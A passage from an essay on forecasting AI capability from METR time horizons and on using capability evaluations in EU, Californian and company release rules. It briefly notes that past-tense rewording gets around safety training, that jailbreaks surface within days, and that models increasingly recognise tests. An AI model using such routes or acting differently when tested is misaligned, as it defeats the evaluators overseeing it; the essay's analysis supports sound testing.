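The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If those ratios still hold, systems with a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite are about five months from a 2,000-hour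 horizon on easily checked software tasks and about two years from a 2,000-hour horizon on ordinary company work. Both estimates use the same doubling time and definition of a horizon.

### Two versions of one scale

A trend can also change because the test does. METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite with version 1.1 in January 2026, and seven systems have published horizons on both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used them to check whether the new scale is simply the old one shifted up or down. He fitted the line

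$$\log_2 H_{1.1} = a + b\,\log_2 H_{1.0}$$

If the new tasks made every horizon longer or shorter by the same factor, $b$ would be 1. Costa's estimate is 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At a slope of 1.21, when a system's horizon doubles on the old scale, it becomes 2.3 times as long on the new one.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days under the old version of the measurement and 131 days under the new one. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though none of these systems had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

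For the 5.6 doublings in the example, switching versions shortens the wait from about 31 months to 24, but it shouldn't change the forecast. If the link between the versions is a straight line, converting both the starting level and the target to the new scale gives the original date. The date moves only because the target stays at "2,000 hours" while the meaning of an hour changes.

The evidence that the scale changed shape depends on two versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023, though. Without them, Costa's slope drops to 1.03, with a margin of error of more than 0.4 either way. Costa tested his result by leaving out one system at a time, but that can't reveal the problem because the other GPT-4 version still fixes the lower end of the line. The slope also varies with the data used. The same calculation on the seven pairs in METR's January announcement gives 1.26, and METR's correction in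 March, which lowered recent horizons most, may account for the difference.

Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 systems in common, if the results were as noisy and as spread out as in his seven. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, and Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of such models on each new version.

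### Seven systems with both measurements

Costa originally set out to forecast capability milestones from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system. That link would be useful to forecasters because growth in compute may slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that companies cannot keep expanding their computing at the recent pace for long, because doing so would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. If capability depends mainly on compute, its growth over time will slow when growth in spending slows.

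There was too little public data for the analysis. Costa collected data on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon.

He also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect them all, and they are not independent confirmations.

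Costa is the sole author and chose the systems partly for the analysis he had planned, so his percentages describe only his own sample, as he acknowledges. METR's data support some of his figures and qualify others. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, also counts 26 models in METR's results file. Costa's 52 results are exactly twice that number, so he apparently counted each system's 50% and 80% horizons separately, although both come from the same curve. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 58%. His finding that no open-weight system has a horizon applies to version 1.1. Under version 1.0, METR added the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, according to its update log.

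The record of capabilities is also much broader than the 62 benchmark results in his audit. The data behind Epoch's index already included 1,324 scores from 179 systems in 2025. The missing compute figures are a more serious problem, because developers keep them secret and a different sample would not reveal them.

### Which curve to extend

Epoch AI's test for acceleration shows how hard it is to choose a trend, even with good data. For each of four measures, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the next six months.

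On three of the measures, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single line gave the best predictions on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. Epoch AI also cautions that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models hardest.

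Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. The curves and lines hardly differ over six months, but they diverge over 20. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then goes from 40 to 2,000 hours in 16 months instead of 20, and becomes infinite after 36 months. Raising the target to 20,000 hours adds only six months, compared with 12 under steady doubling, so a forecaster who believes in this curve doesn't need to know as precisely which horizon corresponds to the target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that people disagree strongly about whether the trend bends upward, and that the answer can change predictions enormously.

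The trend could also flatten. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from expanding reinforcement learning, which was still a small part of developers' computing and could grow quickly only until it became a large part. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, so there is no sign of this slowdown yet. Fitting a curve that levels off wouldn't reveal when the trend will flatten. As METR points out, the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

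### Jumps that depend on the metric

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored about as well as chance and models above a certain size scored much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, which meant that forecasters could not predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

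Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the score counts only perfect answers. The expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model improves by the same amount at each step, but on a chart it seems to learn arithmetic suddenly. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, progress looked smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a stricter score.

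Their reply explains the jumps, but the jumps still matter. A bank needs all ten digits to be right, so the sudden rise is real for the bank. A forecaster can use the smooth measure to anticipate that rise if someone has found a suitable measure in advance.

A metric can also hide a jump. An average over 50 benchmarks rises by only two points when one score goes from zero to 100%. Some jumps remain large when the scale changes. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, the best result on FrontierMath rose from about 2% to 24%. On the logistic curve, the same gain in ability would take a system from 50% to 94%, so the jump was large in both score and ability.

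The choice of scale also affects the measured relationship between tests. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 0.98 when he converted the scores to log-odds, 1.31 when he used the raw scores, and 1.98 when he used their logarithms. The slope of 0.98 would suggest that the harder test shifts every system's result by about the same amount, while the other two would suggest that it changes the measured pace of progress.

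### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

When Cotra published her January forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

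Two weeks later METR published doubling times for three periods. Extending Opus 4.5's horizon over the 13 months from its release to the end of 2026 gives:

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | About 20 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | About 40 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | About 110 hours |

In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in early March. Two days after the correction, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She relied less on the 12-hour figure, which she did not treat as exact, than on the long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved and on projects outside METR's task suite, such as an AI-written compiler.

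The working week reported in November is closest to the middle row. If that is about 40 hours, her January median was too low and her March guess has so far been too high. The comparison is loose because METR measured the November figure on a new suite. Both guesses started from roughly the right level, so most of the difference comes from the pace. Her January forecast for Epoch's index was also too low. She expected a top score of 169 at the end of the year, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November.

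Her errors have not all been in the same direction. She overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast. FrontierMath was the exception, because o3's result came out about a week after she registered her prediction.

One of Cotra's older forecasts went wrong because it relied on a narrow measurement. In a review of the forecast, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander explains that she estimated how quickly better algorithms make training more efficient mainly from one study of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Her estimate was 30% a year, but Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a roughly fourfold gain and the second a 243-fold gain.

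### The evidence behind the November update

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. In November, the same group concluded that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. These findings are compatible because the first combines many measures of progress, while the second covers only AI's contribution to it.

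The change came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best human AI researchers:

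| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

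The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another. This agreement gives little reason to trust the evidence behind them, because the methods share much of that evidence, most of it from one company. The last method gives a later date if the model also has to match METR's lower estimate for May 2026.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't weigh the rest because METR's report is redacted.

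An argument of Cotra's shows how much this range matters. Cotra reasons that progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software, so if AI speeds up only the software, the software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better software in turn takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the software figure. Let $v$ be the overall pace and $s$ the share of normal progress that comes from software. Then

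$$\text{labour speed-up} = \left(1+\frac{v-1}{s}\right)^2$$

With software providing half of normal progress, METR's figures give:

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, she notes, which is some support for the higher rows. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and a pace of 1.4 times normal would mean the company's researchers were working about three times as fast, a much less dramatic change than ten times.

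### Better measurement and better targets

Better data would narrow many disagreements about forecasts. In the example, using a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of seven changes the forecast by 20 months. Adding more long tasks and testing more systems on both old and new versions of the task suite would reduce that uncertainty. If a second organisation measured horizons with its own tasks, the results would show how much of the trend is specific to METR. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments and charities fund continuing evaluation outside the AI companies.

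The same report gives good evidence that data won't be enough. In a survey it cites, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a single question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions.

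The main problem depends on what is being forecast. Cotra's January forecast was about a number that METR would publish, and a better estimate of the recent pace would have removed most of the error. Forecasting when AI will replace a company's engineers also requires knowing how long a time horizon is enough, which even perfect measurements of the horizon would not show. The gap between easily checked software and ordinary company work is as large as the whole increase from 40 to 2,000 hours.

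Forecasters can reduce this second kind of uncertainty by measuring something closer to what they want to predict. The AI Futures Project has been moving from time horizons to how much AI speeds up engineers, and then to the pace of research itself. The later measures need less interpretation, but much of the evidence for them comes from employees' own estimates and confidential company records. They also give less warning, since a company can observe an acceleration in its research only after it has begun.

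## Using capability measurements in regulation and release decisions

A forecaster who gets a date wrong can publish a new one. A company that lets people download a model can't recall it, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is too dangerous to release. Companies and regulators increasingly base such decisions on capability thresholds, levels of capability that trigger safeguards or legal duties. Getting from a test result to a decision takes five steps:

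1. Describe how a model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone attack a water company's computers.
2. Work out which capabilities the harm requires, and at what level.
3. Choose tests that separate models above that level from models below it.
4. Run the tests and allow for error in the results.
5. Release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) made the early case for this approach, focusing on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers can't reliably predict which abilities training will produce, so the paper lists nine dangerous ones to test for, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition and building other AI systems. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme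 harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions.

### Why an average is the wrong evidence

Suppose a cyberattack has five stages and a test has the same number of items on each. Model A succeeds 60% of the time at every stage. Model B always succeeds at three stages and never at the other two. Both average 60%, so a rule that restricts models at an average of 70% would restrict neither.

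If the stages are independent and an attack needs all five, model A completes 7.8% of its attempts ($0.6^5$) and has a 98% chance of completing at least one attack in 50 attempts. Model B never completes an attack by itself, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that a person or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing skill. For someone who can handle model B's two weak stages, model B is more dangerous than model A because every attempt succeeds.

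A decision about a threshold requires the success rate on the whole harmful task and the results for each stage, which show what help a user would have to provide. It also requires the best result from any reasonable set-up, since an attacker won't choose an average one.

### What thirty failures prove

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 30 of an evaluator's attempts. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that the evaluator can't exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

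$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 attempts, this is 9.5%. Someone with a 9.5% chance of success on each try has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate not excluded | Chance of a success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
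| 1,422 | 0.2% | 10% |

To show that a user with 50 tries has at most a 10% chance of success, the evaluator would need 1,422 failures and no successes. Few evaluators could run that many attempts at a task that takes an agent several hours.

The 9.5% is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. Whether 50 attempts is realistic also depends on the type of harm. A hacker with a copy of the target software can test one attack after another and see immediately which works. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might spend weeks and scarce materials on each attempt, and might not recognise a success.

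A low observed success rate also needs a margin for sampling error. If a company sets its threshold at a 20% success rate and the model succeeds in three of 30 attempts, the observed rate of 10% is below the threshold, but the true rate could be as high as about 24%.

These limits account only for chance. They apply to the tasks that the evaluator ran, but an attacker can choose others. Thresholds are therefore affected by the distinction, drawn in NIST's 2026 report on evaluation statistics, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of questions. The limits also hold only if the evaluator elicited the model's best performance. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) compares the problem of eliciting that performance to jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. Developers test extensively for jailbreaks before a release, but users have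 nearly always found one within hours or days.

Results on easier tasks can provide stronger evidence about a model's ability to do a very hard task than repeated failures at the hard task itself. On the logistic curve, a model that solves half the tasks at one level of difficulty will solve only 0.7% of tasks five units harder. Establishing a rate that low directly would take nearly 450 straight failures. This inference works only if the difficulty scale is sound and the curve holds beyond the data. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing across a wide range of difficulty so that evaluators can see a model approaching a threshold before it gets there.

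### The European Union's rules

European Union law requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It also requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Act does not specify which protocols. Until an official European standard exists, a company can follow a voluntary code of practice or show the European Commission that it complies in another way.

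The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a copy of the part of the code that covers these models. In an accompanying statement, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed that the duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

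The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is much more specific than the Act about evaluations, but it leaves the main judgments to the companies:

| The code requires | It leaves open |
|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where each tier begins |
| A safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and failing safeguards | The size of the margin |
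| Elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker could manage | How skilled and well funded that attacker is |
| Results that are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test | How close the match has to be |
| Enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most tests | When less time is acceptable |

The fourth row matters most for predictive validity. A company may support its claim by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This documentation is useful, but it doesn't show how much the differences affect the results.

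There was good reason to leave out fixed numbers, which would have gone out of date quickly, but this means two companies could place the same model in different tiers. Before release, each company has to send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies its choices and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Companies also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, so forecasts like those based on time horizons can now be part of complying with the law.

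The report must include all the relevant results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a broken tool spoiled half the runs, at least one of the five samples would very probably show it, but if it spoiled one run in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five would show it. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

A company can skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe" to an older one that has met the code's conditions. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Comparing benchmarks one by one avoids the problem with averages but makes it easy for a new model to fail by chance. If two models are equally capable and the errors on ten benchmarks are independent, the new model will score higher on at least one of them 99.9% of the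 time, so the outcome depends heavily on what margin counts as negligible. Saturated benchmarks carry the opposite risk, because a more capable model may score no higher than the old one. The code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a wide safety margin.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request access to a model to run its own evaluations, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. It prefers to start with technical discussions. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with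 extra questions for developers of the most advanced models.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to check companies' evaluation results. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff, whereas the code's chairs had called for an AI safety unit of 100. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. A unit of that size can review reports and test a few models itself, but it could hardly repeat every company's evaluations.

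### American and British arrangements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not set the thresholds, prescribe any tests or require outside evaluation. A company could therefore comply by following a weak framework, although critics would be able to read it.

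The British and American government institutes have mainly cooperated with developers. UK AISI began building its evaluation team in November 2023 and has since tested models before release, some of them jointly with its American counterpart. The chairs of the European code observed in 2025 that the British institute had no regulation to enforce. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST and was assigned in 2025 to arrange voluntary testing agreements with developers. NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics is also voluntary. These institutes can bring expertise that a company lacks, but when testing is voluntary, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

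### Developers' own frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of the commitments are conditional, so a given safeguard is triggered when a model reaches a given capability. The frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. METR (2025) has released a public-domain example framework based on the European code.

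Apollo Research describes how OpenAI's rule for releasing models worked in 2024. The company allowed itself to release a model only if the model's risk score was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. It rated o1-preview medium for weapons-related risks and persuasion, so it could release the model. In October 2024, Anthropic's models needed only the second level of its safeguards. Anthropic was still defining the thresholds for the fourth level, so it could hardly test for them yet.

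Some companies judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over many releases, however, risk could build up, since each model might add only slightly to the risk of the one before. Bengio and colleagues also find no established way for others to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

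### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, training language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In a medical study with more than 300,000 real interactions, models that did well on benchmarks still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

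Small changes in wording that testers didn't think of can also cause new failures. Researchers found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training. This is a serious problem for a company that releases a dangerous model because it trusts the safeguards, since those safeguards must also work on requests that nobody has tried yet.

Apollo Research had earlier used a similar phrase, the "evals gap", for a shortage of good tests. In its experience, policymakers and companies overestimated how many good tests existed and underestimated how long they took to build. A good set of tests for one type of risk could take a small research team months, and running the tests was often only about a tenth of the total effort. Apollo considered existing tests spot checks that covered a few of the ways each kind of harm could happen. It expected the shortage to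 get worse, because more capable models can do more things and testing an agent takes more work than marking answers to questions.

Part of this complaint is now outdated. The European code requires its signatories to define measurable tiers, and regulators can enforce the underlying duty. The stakes have also risen, as Apollo predicted. In 2024 most models seemed too weak for a test result to have expensive consequences. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. By late 2026, Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon reach its threshold for accelerating AI research.

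Testing has become harder, as models now score near the maximum on long tasks and more often recognise that they are being tested. It is difficult to judge whether coverage has improved, because Apollo based its view on conversations with other people in the field, which provide no baseline for measuring change.

### Outside evaluators

The European code requires companies to use qualified, independent evaluators as well as their own staff. It makes exceptions for "similarly safe" models and for a company that searches early and can't find anyone suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. A company that can't find an evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies are supposed to give outside evaluators adequate time, computing and information, including access where appropriate to the version of the model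 with the fewest safeguards. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half the period that the code gives as an example of adequate time.

Outsiders can also find problems after release. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is far behind software security in handling reports of flaws. It proposes standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers, and company programmes that welcome reports on a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them from legal action. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, which matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

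The European code requires companies to give selected outside evaluators free access to released models. Companies may not retaliate against these evaluators for responsible testing, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are for evaluators, so they may not help an ordinary user who finds a flaw by chance. Free access also doesn't cover evaluators' wages.

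### Objections to governing by evaluation

Shevlane and colleagues themselves warned that people may put too much faith in tests and release dangerous models with a false sense of security. The usual reply is that a flawed test is better than none, but that depends on what a company does with a pass. Suppose that ten of every 100 models are dangerous and that safeguards after release, such as monitoring, prevent half the harm. The company holds back every dangerous model that its test catches. The table counts the harm that remains, where an unguarded dangerous model counts as one:

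| Test | Safeguards kept on every released model | Safeguards dropped from models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – |
| Catches 60% of dangerous models | 2 | 4 |
| Catches 40% of dangerous models | 3 | 6 |

Even the weaker test helps as long as the safeguards stay in place. But if a pass becomes a reason to remove them, the weaker test results in more harm than no test. So although the objection is a poor argument against testing, it is a good argument against rules that relax other precautions after a pass.

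Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, makes the more general case for imperfect tests. He accepts that scores are often hard to interpret and shouldn't simply be trusted, but argues that ignoring them is also a mistake. Without evaluations, policymakers would usually decide with no evidence, and the first piece of evidence tends to be the most valuable. Manheim argues that for a result to be useful, its readers need to know exactly what the evaluators did, what the result implies and what anyone should do in response. Thresholds help readers know how to respond, but readers often still don't know what the evaluators did or what the result implies, partly because companies don't publish enough detail.

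A second objection is that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks a capability. This is true, and the best reply is to put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to add safeguards unless they could rule the capability out. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they couldn't rule out that their models could help someone build a weapon, although they hadn't shown that the models could. But tests can never rule a danger out completely, so a company that applied this rule strictly would need every safeguard on every model. Somebody has to decide how small the remaining chance of danger must be, and neither the European code nor California's law specifies a number.

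Testing also takes time and money. Six people paid $500,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million for six months, which is 0.5% of a $300 million development budget. A company would need many such teams to cover every serious risk, but could probably afford them. Delay may be a bigger problem. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a fifth in four weeks, so a company that spends 20 business days on tests gives its rivals a noticeable chance to catch up. This is an argument for requiring tests by law, because a duty that applies to every company removes much of that disadvantage. A law does little about competitors outside its reach, however, and small companies may struggle to afford even the tests themselves. The European code allows small companies to submit simpler reports and offers them help.

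Developers still run most of the tests on their own models, and they benefit greatly when those models pass. Shevlane and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which designed cars to pass emissions tests, but they still consider internal testing irreplaceable because a company's own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside evaluators and regulators can check that work if they have access to the model, the complete results and enough time. The European rules provide for all three in principle. But the company still writes the report, chooses the evaluators and sets the threshold, so the AI Office's willingness to reject a bad report may matter more than any single test.
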